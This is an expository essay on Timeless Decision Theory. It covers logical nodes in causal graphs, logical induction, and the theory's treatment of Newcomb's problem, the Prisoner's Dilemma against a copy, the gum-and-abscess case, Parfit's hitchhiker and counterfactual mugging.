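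Yudkowsky calls the node's value the "Platonic output". In his account, the node describes the observer's uncertainty, and its arrows do not mean that an abstract number physically lights up a screen. This uncertainty obeys the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about physical causes. He points out that fundamental physics has no object called a calculator either, but people can still make good predictions using a graph with a variable for one. The graph combines uncertainty about which physical world is actual with uncertainty about what the facts imply. For the second kind, the observer has to consider what Yudkowsky, following the philosopher M. J. Cresswell, calls "impossible possible worlds". One of these is the world in which the product is 669,168, which contains a contradiction that she has not yet found.

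### Where the probabilities could come from

The node needs a prior probability, and Yudkowsky does not say how to calculate one. He thinks the question is separate from the decision rule, and that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now.

Standard probability theory rules out the observer's 50%, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 100%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If that claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, since anything implies a mathematical truth. A claim can't be less probable than something that implies it, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would have to be certain about the digit, even without having computed it. By the same reasoning, the observer should be certain that the product is 669,186.

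This complicates the appeal to betting losses. Yudkowsky relies on the traditional argument that an agent whose beliefs violate the probability axioms will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But a bookmaker who can multiply can also make a sure profit from the observer's 50%, by buying tickets from her for 50 cents that pay $1 if the product is 669,186. If any sure loss counted against a set of beliefs, her 50% would be as bad as the assumption that the screens are independent.

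The bookmaker can exploit the 50% probability only by doing the multiplication, which gives him knowledge she lacks. But to sell her a worthless ticket for $25, he only has to know that both machines are doing the same computation, which she also knows.

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also limit what a bookmaker can compute. In logical induction, their method, a reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises the probabilities each day, while a slow deductive process proves theorems. They treat each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a finite amount. Polynomial time here means time that grows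 no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

This criterion gives sensible probabilities to facts that nobody has worked out. Suppose there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π, and the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" stays at 20 cents as *n* grows. A trader who keeps selling these shares pays out $1 on about one in ten of them, so the trader makes an average of about 10 cents a share, and the total profit grows without limit. In a logical inductor, the price must therefore settle near 10 cents before anyone has computed the digits.

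Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices. According to the forum post *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, their algorithm runs a market of every possible polynomial-time trader and is extremely slow.

The guarantee does not determine what the observer should believe about one particular product. Suppose shares in "the product is 669,186" and "the product is 669,168" each cost 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out $1, for a profit of 20 cents. The criterion rules out only unlimited profits, which traders could make from this mistake only if it kept recurring over an endless series of similar products. A logical inductor must therefore get such questions right in the long run, but its price for this product on this Tuesday could be almost anything.

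Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, saying that most of their guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply, and that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and note that the algorithm does not make decisions. It assigns probabilities to sentences about the outputs of programs, but it does not produce a causal graph, and TDT also requires a way to determine what would follow if a computation had returned a different output.

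Yudkowsky is right that the prior is a separate question for the calculators. The third ticket is worthless and the fourth pays $2.10 whatever the observer's prior is, so the argument for linking the screens does not require a theory of logical probability.

### Do logically related variables belong in a causal graph?

The philosophy of causation gives a reason to leave the node out of the graph. The variables in a causal graph are supposed to be distinct. A room's temperature in Celsius is perfectly correlated with its temperature in Fahrenheit, but an arrow between them would present a relation that holds by definition as a causal one. The philosopher James Woodward proposes a test for distinctness called independent fixability. Variables pass if one could set each to any of its possible values while setting the others to any of theirs. Setting them this way need not be practical, but logic,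 mathematics and definitions must allow it. The two temperatures fail because no room can be at 0 °C and 100 °F at once.

Someone could change what either screen shows by taping a false number over it, but no intervention on the node for the product could make 678 × 987 equal 669,168. Treating 669,186 as the only value the node can take would remove the need for such an intervention, but it would also make the node a constant, which can't explain a correlation.

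This test relies on the view that if one thing causes another, then changing the first in the right way should change the second (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that the Markov condition is implicit in this view, so one cannot give up the condition without giving up the view. An opponent of TDT can use this to argue that the condition applies only to things someone could in principle manipulate, and so does not support a node for the product of two numbers.

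The best reply is that the node doesn't have to be a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), Pearl treats the Markov condition as a mathematical theorem that holds when the random terms are independent. The graph then correctly describes which variables screen off which. The proof doesn't depend on what the variables stand for. A graph with the logical node and the two screens satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so the observer can trust the inferences she draws from the graph.

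The encyclopedia's own example of insufficiently distinct variables supports this reply. Suppose X, Y and Z are unrelated quantities, and define U = X + Y and W = Y + Z. U and W are correlated although neither causes the other, so the Markov condition fails for a graph that contains only U and W. The sums in Mongolia and on Neptune had the same form, with the local dice as X and Z and the number in both envelopes as Y. The probabilities are the same whether a person calculates the sums or they hold by definition, and in both cases adding Y to the graph restores the condition.

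A defender of TDT can also answer the objection with Hausman and Woodward's (2004) *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, which argues that violations of the condition conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Anyone who disallows the node but agrees that the screens will match must accept an unexplained correlation between the screen in Mongolia and the one on Neptune.

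The objector can deny that there is any correlation to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists treat the Markov condition as an empirical claim about the probabilities that a causal structure produces. Working calculators always show 669,186 for 678 × 987. Two such calculators each show it with probability 1, and both show it together with probability 1, so their outputs are independent. On this view, the outputs are correlated only in the beliefs of someone who hasn't done the multiplication.

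That is a fair description of the case, but the observer still has to bet on the beliefs she has, and she needs the node to keep them consistent with what she knows about the machines. The objection is stronger against the next step in TDT, where an agent uses a logical node to work out what its choice would bring about. Being able to draw inferences through a variable is not by itself a reason to treat it as something to intervene on.

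The direction of the arrows raises a similar difficulty. The bets show that the product links the screens, but three graphs would produce the same correlations. The arrows could run from Mongolia's screen to the product to Neptune's screen, along the same chain in reverse, or from the product to both screens. Only interventions can distinguish these graphs. If someone tapes 669,168 over Mongolia's screen, Neptune's still shows 669,186, which rules out the chain that starts in Mongolia. Taping over Neptune's screen rules out the reverse chain, leaving the graph Yudkowsky drew, with arrows from the product to both screens. Nobody can perform the direct test, which would be to change the product and see whether both screens change.

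Graphs with more than one logical node are harder still. The product 678 × 988 is exactly 678 more than 678 × 987, so anyone who knows either can easily find the other. An arrow in either direction would lead to the right inferences, and we can't tape over either product to see which arrow is correct. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says that TDT is incomplete when computations depend on other computations, correlate with them uncertainly, or reason about them abstractly without simulating them exactly. Yudkowsky adds that standard causal decision theory is worse off, since it takes all its counterfactuals as given. In the 2010 report, he describes his graph as the obvious way to add "a single computational uncertainty". Newcomb's problem may require more than that, because a predictor could forecast the player's choice by reasoning about the player's computation without running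 it.

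## Choosing as the output of a shared computation

TDT's second addition to the causal graph is a logical node for the agent's own decision. The agent treats its upcoming choice the way the observer treated 678 × 987, as the unknown output of a computation that several physical processes may carry out. This is simplest to analyse when the predictor actually runs the player's computation.

### Andy and his simulation

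Yudkowsky imagines a player called Andy, whose mind runs on hardware that can be copied exactly. His surroundings can be copied exactly too, so a copy of Andy can have the same experiences as he does. Andy might be a person who has moved from a brain to a computer, a procedure that the AI researcher Hans Moravec described in 1988 and called uploading. Readers who doubt that a human mind could be copied can take Andy to be some other kind of agent.

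Just after 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings. It runs the copy through the whole game, including a recorded announcement that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. The predictor fills the box if the simulated Andy takes only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same announcement and chooses.

The timing is the same as in the standard problem, so nothing Andy does at 8 a.m. can change what is in the box. But the forecast can be wrong only if the hardware fails, just as two calculators can give different answers to the same multiplication only if one is broken. Yudkowsky also offers the story as a reply to philosophers who call Newcomb's problem logically impossible, since it describes a mechanism that would produce the predictor's record of accuracy.

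Suppose a bystander inspects Andy completely at 7 a.m. but cannot simulate him. She doesn't know what he will choose, but she knows the simulation will make the same choice. As with the two calculators, a graph with only physical variables would wrongly make the two choices independent once she has inspected Andy's starting state. She therefore adds a logical node, *C*, for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to the simulation's choice and Andy's choice at 8 a.m.

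If she thinks it 60% likely that Andy's computation returns "opaque box alone", she also thinks it 60% likely that the box is full. Andy can use the same graph to roughly predict his own choice. Both uses are only predictions, and Yudkowsky stresses that people can use such a graph for its probabilities without adopting TDT as their rule for choosing.

### Decisions have causes

The usual way of drawing an intervention hides the link between a decision and its causes. Yudkowsky discusses another of Pearl's methods, which draws the intervention on the sidewalk as a separate variable with an arrow to wetness. This variable has an idle value, which lets the weather determine the wetness, and another value for each way of setting the wetness. The intervention still has causes, but no arrow leads into its variable because those causes are unrelated to the rest of the graph. The same is true of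 the season.

Human decisions often fail to meet that condition. Someone testing whether a wet sidewalk causes rain may wait for a shower to pass before emptying the bucket, so the weather affects the experiment. Medical researchers toss coins to assign patients to treatments because their own decisions might depend on how ill the patients look. According to Yudkowsky, the coin is useful because it is independent of the patients' condition, and randomness alone would not be enough. Even a truly random series of tosses would not work if an earlier trial had used it to assign the same patients to another drug.

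People also often predict one another's decisions by thinking about the causes. For example, anyone can predict that a pedestrian is more likely to stoop for a $50 bill than for a $1 bill. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is very good at this, so Andy's decision is related to the contents of the box. This relation makes the game unusual. Andy leaves it out if he represents his decision as an intervention from outside the graph, and he can include it by adding the node *C*.

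### The procedure

Yudkowsky describes a procedure in which the agent's computation calculates, for each possible output, the expected utility of the world if it returned that output. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. With a graph, this procedure takes six steps.

1. Draw the physical graph, with the outcomes the agent cares about and whatever affects them.
2. Add a logical node for each computation that has an unknown output and several instances, and draw an arrow from the node to every instance. One of these nodes, *C*, stands for the output of the computation that the agent is now carrying out.
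3. Condition on what the agent knows about the starting state of that computation, such as its own preferences, so that its choice gives it no further evidence about where they came from.
4. For each available act *a*, intervene on *C*. Delete any arrows into *C*, set it to *a*, and recalculate everything downstream, including events that have already happened.
5. Work out the expected utility of each result.
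6. Return the act with the highest expected utility.

Steps 3 to 5 give the formula

EU(a) = Σ u(o) · p(o | do(C = a), k),

where the sum again runs over all the outcomes. *C* is the logical node for the output of the agent's decision computation, and *k* is what the agent knows about that computation's starting state. CDT's formula has do(a) in place of do(C = a), because a causal agent sets the physical act. The TDT formula restates one from *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which uses the probability that an outcome would follow if "this computation" returned a given act.

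The words "this computation" refer to the calculation in which they occur. Such self-reference is legitimate because logicians since Kurt Gödel have known how to write formulas that refer to themselves. But an agent that tried to find the value of *C* by running its own decision computation would have to run it again inside that run, and so on without end. In step 4, the agent avoids this regress by supposing a value for *C* and working out what follows, which doesn't require knowing its decision beforehand.

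Step 4 also blocks a fallacy that Yudkowsky (2009) describes in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. Suppose an agent can choose among acts numbered 1 to 7, each worth its number. The agent works out that act 7 is worth 7. It then considers act 6 and reasons that, since it always picks the best act, it would pick act 6 only if act 6 were worth at least 7. The inference is sound, but its conclusion contradicts the fact that act 6 is worth 6. The agent has mistakenly reasoned backwards from the output of the computation to the values that determine it. Deleting the arrows into *C* rules this out, just as someone who wets the sidewalk with a bucket cannot infer from the wet sidewalk that it has rained.

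No arrows lead into *C* in Andy's graph, so intervening on *C* deletes nothing and gives the same numbers as conditioning on it. In a fuller graph, with arrows into *C* from nodes for the values of the acts, the two operations would differ and the agent would have to intervene.

The 2010 report never gives a formal algorithm. Yudkowsky postpones it because he wants to add steps related to ratifiability, an idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who supposes that it has settled on that choice. Yudkowsky says the best way to justify these steps is to work through a problem that requires them. He then turns to free will and determinism.

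### Altair's version

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2023) gives a more explicit formulation. It uses the same expected-utility formula and causal graph for evidential, causal and timeless agents. The agents differ only in what they do to the graph before they read probabilities from it.

In its causal graph, a TDT agent gives all the physical instances of one logical fact a single parent node, and it recognises the output of its own decision algorithm as one of these facts. It then treats the node for that output as its decision and cuts the arrows leading into it, just as a causal agent cuts the arrows leading into its act.

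For a large graph, Altair describes a procedure in which the agent finds the nodes that are results of computations and groups those that come from the same computation. Each group gets a logical parent. Like Yudkowsky, Altair leaves the prior probabilities to some other process.

Altair admits that nobody has an algorithm for deciding where logical nodes belong or what conditional probabilities to give them, so the method is mechanical only after someone has drawn the graph. Causal agents need a graph too, but a TDT agent must also judge which processes run the same computation as it does, and its choice can depend entirely on that judgement.

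### Newcomb's problem with the new node

Once Andy has conditioned on his starting state, the joint probability for his game is

p(C, simulation, contents, act | k) = p(C) · p(simulation | C) · p(contents | simulation) · p(act | C).

Adding the node does not change what a causal agent does, because he still intervenes on the act and removes the last factor. If he thinks it 60% likely that his computation returns "opaque box alone", he values taking the opaque box alone at $600,000 and taking both boxes at $601,000.

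A TDT agent intervenes on *C* and strikes out the first factor instead:

p(simulation, contents, act | do(C = a), k) = p(simulation | C = a) · p(contents | simulation) · p(act | C = a).

If Andy sets *C* to "opaque box alone", the simulation takes one box, the predictor fills it, and Andy gets $1,000,000 when he takes it at 8 a.m. If he sets *C* to "both boxes", the simulation takes both, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and Andy gets $1,000. He therefore takes one box. This calculation doesn't use the 60%, so he doesn't have to predict his own choice before he makes it.

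The predictor need not be perfect. Suppose that its forecast matches the output of Andy's computation with probability *r*, whichever output that is. (Yudkowsky represents this with an arrow from the computation to the forecast, a device he calls somewhat ad hoc.) Then

EU(opaque box alone) = 1,000,000r

EU(both boxes) = 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r = 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000.

Taking one box is better when *r* is greater than 0.5005. For a predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000, one box is worth $999,000 and both are worth $2,000. If the predictor is right only half the time, one box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000, so a TDT agent takes both.

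TDT gives the same threshold and values as EDT, because every correlation between Andy's act and the box comes from *C*. TDT and EDT can disagree when the correlation has another source, such as a gene that affects both a person's choices and their health.

TDT also handles the side bet that misled the causal agent who believed the box was 63% likely to be full. When Andy considers the button that takes both boxes and bets $100 that the opaque box is full, he supposes that the simulation presses it too. The box would then be empty, so he values the button at $900, which is what it would pay.

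### Does the graph assume the answer?

In TDT's graph, a change to one instance changes all the others, so one can object that TDT gets the million by stipulation. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* answers that the description of the game determines the graph, by the same reasoning that required a node for the calculators' product. Yudkowsky invites critics to produce another graph that fits the same facts.

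This is a good argument for including the node, but it doesn't establish that Andy should intervene there. A causal theorist can accept the node and still cut the arrow into the act, as in the calculation with the 60%. Yudkowsky objects that this cut has Andy imagine one computation returning different answers in the simulation and at 8 a.m., which Andy knows cannot happen. The causal theorist can reply, as before, that the cut represents an outside force pressing the button, which doesn't require Andy's computation to return anything unusual.

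Andy's game also gives a causal agent a reason to take one box. The simulated Andy hears the same recording and has the same thoughts, so Andy can't tell whether he is the simulation. Suppose he cares about how much the original Andy receives, and let *h* be his probability of being the simulation. If he is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If he is the original, taking both boxes gains $1,000. Causal reasoning therefore favors one box whenever 1,000,000h is greater than 1,000(1 − h), which holds for any *h* above about 0.1%. Unless Andy is nearly certain that he is the original, a game between two copies who are both real players is a better test of the difference between the theories.

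### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they play only once and each cares only about their own score. The scores are as follows, with the agent's first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let the other player be an exact copy of the agent in an identical room. A causal agent treats the copy's move as something its own move cannot affect. Let *c* be its probability that the copy cooperates. Then

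EU(cooperate) = 3c

EU(defect) = 5c + 1(1 − c) = 4c + 1.

Defecting is better by *c* + 1 for every value of *c*. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had cooperated.

A TDT agent draws an arrow from *C* to each player's move. If it sets *C* to "cooperate", both players cooperate and it scores 3. If it sets *C* to "defect", both defect and it scores 1, so it cooperates. It would prefer to score 5, but any reasoning that led it to defect would lead its copy to defect as well, so on this graph no output of *C* produces that score.

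The agent doesn't need to care about its copy's score, but the two players must be carrying out the same computation, even though each is trying to help a different person. Yudkowsky discusses this difficulty in another problem, where Mary works out what is best for Mary and Norman works out what is best for Norman. If each replaces the name with "I", they are working on the same question, and he proposes treating their decisions as outputs of a single computation.

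Causal theorists can object that the agent's cooperation doesn't cause its copy to cooperate, and that the agent would score more by defecting whatever the copy does. A TDT agent agrees that neither move causes the other, but denies that it can hold the copy's move fixed while it considers a different output for the computation they share. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, but here there is no question of whether a predictor might be rewarding irrationality or whether the agent might be a simulation.

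### Superrationality and less exact copies

The idea that similar reasoners should cooperate is older than TDT. Altair traces the theory's inspiration to superrationality, from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Superrational players assume that anyone who reasons as well as they do will reach the same answer, so they choose the answer that is best if everyone gives it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means cooperating. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality. TDT represents the assumption that players will agree as an arrow in a graph, and the agent can leave out that arrow if the other player reasons differently.

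The payoffs determine how similar the players must be for cooperation to be the better choice. Let *s* be the probability that the other player's move matches the output of the agent's computation, whichever output that is. The expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s for defecting, so the agent should cooperate only if *s* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Altair suggests that in many cases an agent can reasonably assume a more than 50% chance that the other player cooperates, given that the agent does. With these payoffs, a chance above 50% would not by itself justify cooperating.

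In Altair's graph for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent's move has a logical parent for each algorithm the opponent might be using. One of these is TDT, and the agent's move shares that parent. How much each parent matters depends on how likely the opponent is to use that algorithm. Suppose the opponent follows TDT with probability *t* and otherwise always defects. The agent expects 3*t* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if *t* is greater than 1/3. If an opponent that doesn't follow TDT always cooperates instead, the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 5 − 4*t* from defecting, so it cooperates if *t* is greater than 1/2. When the agent is certain that its opponent always cooperates, it defects and scores 5.

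A causal player can profit from this willingness to cooperate in a mixed population. One commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* imagines someone who must submit a program to play against TDT programs. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The TDT programs have access to the submitted program's code, but each assigns equal probability to facing that program or another TDT program.

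If the submitted program follows CDT, a TDT program's expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates, and the CDT program defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT entry would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that the case falls outside the problems for which he had claimed success, because the TDT programs respond to how the submitted program decides as well as to what it decides. He is right, but the restriction is substantial, since agents who can read one another's code may often respond in this way. The example also doesn't favour causal reasoning in the person making the entry, because, as the commenter points out, a TDT agent choosing which program to submit would submit the CDT one too.

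Computer scientists have also studied cooperation between copies by writing programs. Altair describes a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed that a program which cooperates only with opponents that have the same source code will cooperate with itself. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev showed that the code need not be identical. His program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate if they have enough time to search. But his program also cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, where a TDT agent would defect, so Altair doesn't count it as a true example of TDT.

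### Where the two theories intervene

One can also state TDT in terms of a physical agent's act. A proposal by Gary Drescher prompted *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, and in his reply to it he suggested that the agent could ask what would be true "if-timelessly" it performed a certain act. The answer covers everything downstream of the computation's output, wherever the computation runs, whereas under CDT it covers only what is downstream of the act itself.

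| | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent intervenes | Its physical act | The logical node for its computation's output |
| Arrows it deletes | Those into the act | Those into the logical node |
| What moves in Andy's game | His choice at 8 a.m. and his payoff | The simulation's choice, the contents of the box, his choice at 8 a.m. and his payoff |
| What stays fixed in Andy's game | His state at 7 a.m., the simulation's choice and the contents of the box | His state at 7 a.m. and the predictor's rule for filling the box |
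| What moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | The agent's move and both scores | Both moves and both scores |
| What stays fixed in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Both starting states, the payoff table and the copy's move | Both starting states and the payoff table |
| What the agent chooses | Both boxes; defect | The opaque box alone; cooperate |

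## What the agent holds fixed because it already knows it

TDT and EDT agree about Newcomb's problem, but their advice can differ when an act is evidence about something the agent's computation doesn't affect, such as a gene, or when the agent has already seen the result of a forecast. In these cases, the agent knows or could find out facts that it must either hold fixed or recompute for each option. TDT's rule for deciding which to do helps the agent in several cases and costs it money in at least one.

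### Gum and throat abscesses

Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Chewing gum helps them because it produces saliva that kills the bacteria that cause abscesses. The two traits could have evolved together, since carriers who chewed gum would be more likely to survive. The death rates are as follows.

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
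|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk for people with the gene and for people without it. Gum-chewers as a whole still die more often than other people, because most of them have the gene. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which the trend within every group is the opposite of the trend in the whole population.

Philosophers call this case Solomon's problem, or the smoking lesion when it involves cigarettes and cancer. In Gibbard and Harper's version, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Rulers without charisma often do this and often lose their thrones, but their ignoble bearing provokes the revolts. Yudkowsky uses gum instead of cigarettes in his version because smoking does cause cancer, and people often answer logical puzzles from common sense instead of from the premises.

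Suppose someone thinks she has a 50% chance of having the gene. Intervening on her act leaves that probability alone, so

p(death | do(chew)) = 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 48.5%

p(death | do(abstain)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 55%.

Chewing is better by 6.5 percentage points. If her probability of having the gene is *g*, the advantage is 3 + 7*g* points, so she should chew whatever *g* is.

An evidential agent uses a different *g* for each act. Suppose that 90% of chewers have the gene and 10% of other people do. Then

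p(death | chew) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 80.9%

p(death | abstain) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 19.8%,

and the evidential agent abstains. Even a weak correlation has this effect. If 54% of chewers and 46% of other people had the gene, abstaining would still look slightly safer.

Abstaining seems to be a mistake, since it gives up the gum's protection without removing the gene. In 1969 Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain why they would follow dominance in cases like this but not in Newcomb's problem. A TDT agent can answer that its causal graph has an arrow from its computation to the predictor's forecast but not to the gene.

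### The gene selects a computation but not its output

Yudkowsky first asks how these statistics could persist among people who knew about them. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would chew gum as soon as the table came out, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. If only some people had read the research, the same would be true among those readers. To keep the correlation, he supposes that most people are instinctive evidential reasoners who avoid gum, and that the gene gives its carriers a different way of deciding.

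In his graph, the gene has arrows to abscesses and to the person's act. Two logical nodes also have arrows to the act. *E* is the output of the computation that people without the gene carry out, and *X* is the output of the one that gene-bearers carry out. The gene determines which of these controls a person's act, but it has no arrow to either. Similarly, someone using a calculator can decide which multiplication to enter but not what the product will be.

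Louie has the gene but gives himself a 50% chance of having it. He knows that *E* returns "abstain". If he sets *X* to "chew", his risk of death is 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%. If he sets *X* to "abstain", it is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%. The probability of the gene is 50% in both sums because it doesn't depend on *X*. If Louie works out which computation he is carrying out, he learns that he has the gene, and his risk is then 89% if he chews and 99% if he doesn't. He should chew whether or not he works this out.

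Louie agrees that a stranger's chewing gum is evidence that the stranger has the gene, but he doesn't think that abstaining would give him evidence that he lacks it himself. If *X* returned "abstain", every gene-bearer would abstain, and abstaining would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene. A gene-bearer who hopes that abstaining will make him safer is imagining that *X* has one output for him and another for everyone else who runs it.

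An evidential agent could also find the mistake by experiment. Suppose he lacks the gene, abscesses are uncomfortable but not fatal, and each day brings a new chance of getting one. If he chewed gum for a few months, he would get abscesses at the low rate of chewers without the gene. He had avoided gum because he expected to get them at the much higher average rate for all chewers.

A causal agent also chews the gum, but *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* identifies an error in his arithmetic in the parallel smoking case. He uses the gene's average frequency in the population, although smokers are more likely than average to have it. The error doesn't change his choice there, because smoking is better at any frequency, but the same kind of error leads a causal agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the gum case, a causal theorist could avoid the error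 by having the agent consult his own desires before he intervenes.

### The tickle defence

Consulting one's desires also helps an evidential agent. In 1984 the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that the gene can affect a person's choice only through something like an urge to chew, the "tickle" that gives his defence of EDT its name. An agent who notices the urge already has any evidence about the gene that chewing would give her, because the urge screens off the act from the gene. If the urge is a perfect sign of the gene, she compares 89% with 99% if she has it and 8% with 11% if she doesn't, and she chews in both cases. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene makes people both like grapes and spontaneously combust, and someone who already wants grapes may as well eat them.

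For agents that can't observe their own motives, Eells proposed making a tentative decision, treating it as evidence, and reconsidering until the decision stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that this process isn't guaranteed to end. Eells also concluded that an evidential agent who reasoned this way would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Many decision theorists at the time thought this favoured the defence, but Yudkowsky wants a theory that tells an agent both to chew gum and to take one box, and gives a reason for doing so.

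TDT includes the first version of the tickle defence as the third step of its procedure, in which the agent conditions on the starting state of its computation. If the agent's preferences include a liking for gum, it learns about the gene at this step. It can still take one box in Newcomb's problem, because it can't tell from its starting state what the computation will return, and the forecast depends on that output.

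This solution requires the agent to know its own preferences. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, an agent that can't observe its own utility function falls outside the theory as formulated. Yudkowsky and Soares cover that case for Functional Decision Theory (FDT), TDT's successor, by supposing that a lesion determines whether an agent values smoking at $1,000 or at −$1. The agent therefore can't tell which of two decision functions it is carrying out. Let *p* be its probability of having the lesion. If it sets the output of the smoking-lover's function to "smoke", it expects to gain $1,000 × *p* without changing *p*, so it smokes.

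They nevertheless call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Its agents must choose without knowing what they want. In a population of evidential agents, nobody would smoke, so the statistics that deter an evidential agent from smoking could only come from people who decide differently. These complaints are fair and make the gum case weak evidence against EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a better test, in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. The letter explains all this.

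An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while if she refuses, she has termites. She pays even if she knows all her own desires, because the correlation comes from the rule for sending letters. But paying doesn't remove termites. If 5% of houses have them, someone who would pay loses an average of 0.05 × $1,000,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $50,950, compared with $50,000 for someone who would refuse. Causal and FDT agents refuse. So does a TDT agent, because its output affects the forecast, and therefore whether the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites.

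### The driver who has already kept her side

The agent knows about the letter, and the letter also depends on what the agent would do. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives TDT's rule for such facts. If the agent already knows a consequence of its output, it works out what that consequence would have been under each option.

The rule matters most in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A selfish agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if she expects it to go to a cash machine on arrival and pay her $1,000. She can't enforce the payment, but she predicts with 99% accuracy whether people will pay. For the agent, being left to die would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Suppose the driver has taken the agent to the city, and it is now standing at the cash machine.

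Once in the city, a causal agent sees that paying would cost $1,000 and gain nothing. An evidential agent agrees, because it has already conditioned on being in the city, so paying is evidence only of losing $1,000. Both know in the desert that they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

A TDT agent draws an arrow from its computation to the driver's forecast, because the forecast was about what this computation would return at the cash machine. Another arrow runs from the forecast to the ride. The agent therefore reconsiders even the ride it has already had:

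EU(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

EU(refuse) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

The agent pays, and the driver, expecting this, almost always gives it a ride. The agent needs no binding commitment. It would pay even if it hadn't known about the driver's forecast when she made it, as long as it later learned that she was a good judge. With these payoffs, she would only need to be right slightly more than 50% of the time.

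This is the clearest practical difference between TDT and EDT. Both theories account for the link between the act and the forecast, but an evidential agent loses the benefit of that link once it sees the result of the forecast. The same thing happens in the philosopher Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it forecasts that the player will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an evidential player would pay for a blindfold, because she would take both boxes if she could see the million, and the predictor, knowing this, would leave the large box empty.

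They consider this problem equivalent to the hitchhiker's and find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that the stories distract people, since one puts the money in plain sight and in the other an agent that didn't pay would be cheating someone who had saved its life.

The agent at the cash machine knows that it isn't in the desert, and TDT doesn't require it to doubt this. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios that an agent considers to notes on scratch paper, which help it to choose but aren't among its beliefs. Every decision theory has an agent consider some scenarios that won't happen. This case is unusual because the agent can already see that the scenario it is considering didn't happen.

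The rule also makes the third step of the procedure harder to apply. The agent remembers the ride when it starts to calculate, so the ride seems to be part of its starting state. If it held that memory fixed, as it does its taste for gum, it would refuse to pay. It therefore has to work out which of the facts it knows depend on its output, which requires a correct graph.

### A coin that has already landed

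Other facts don't depend on the agent's output. In counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, the agent knows the rules, and the predictor asks for the money.

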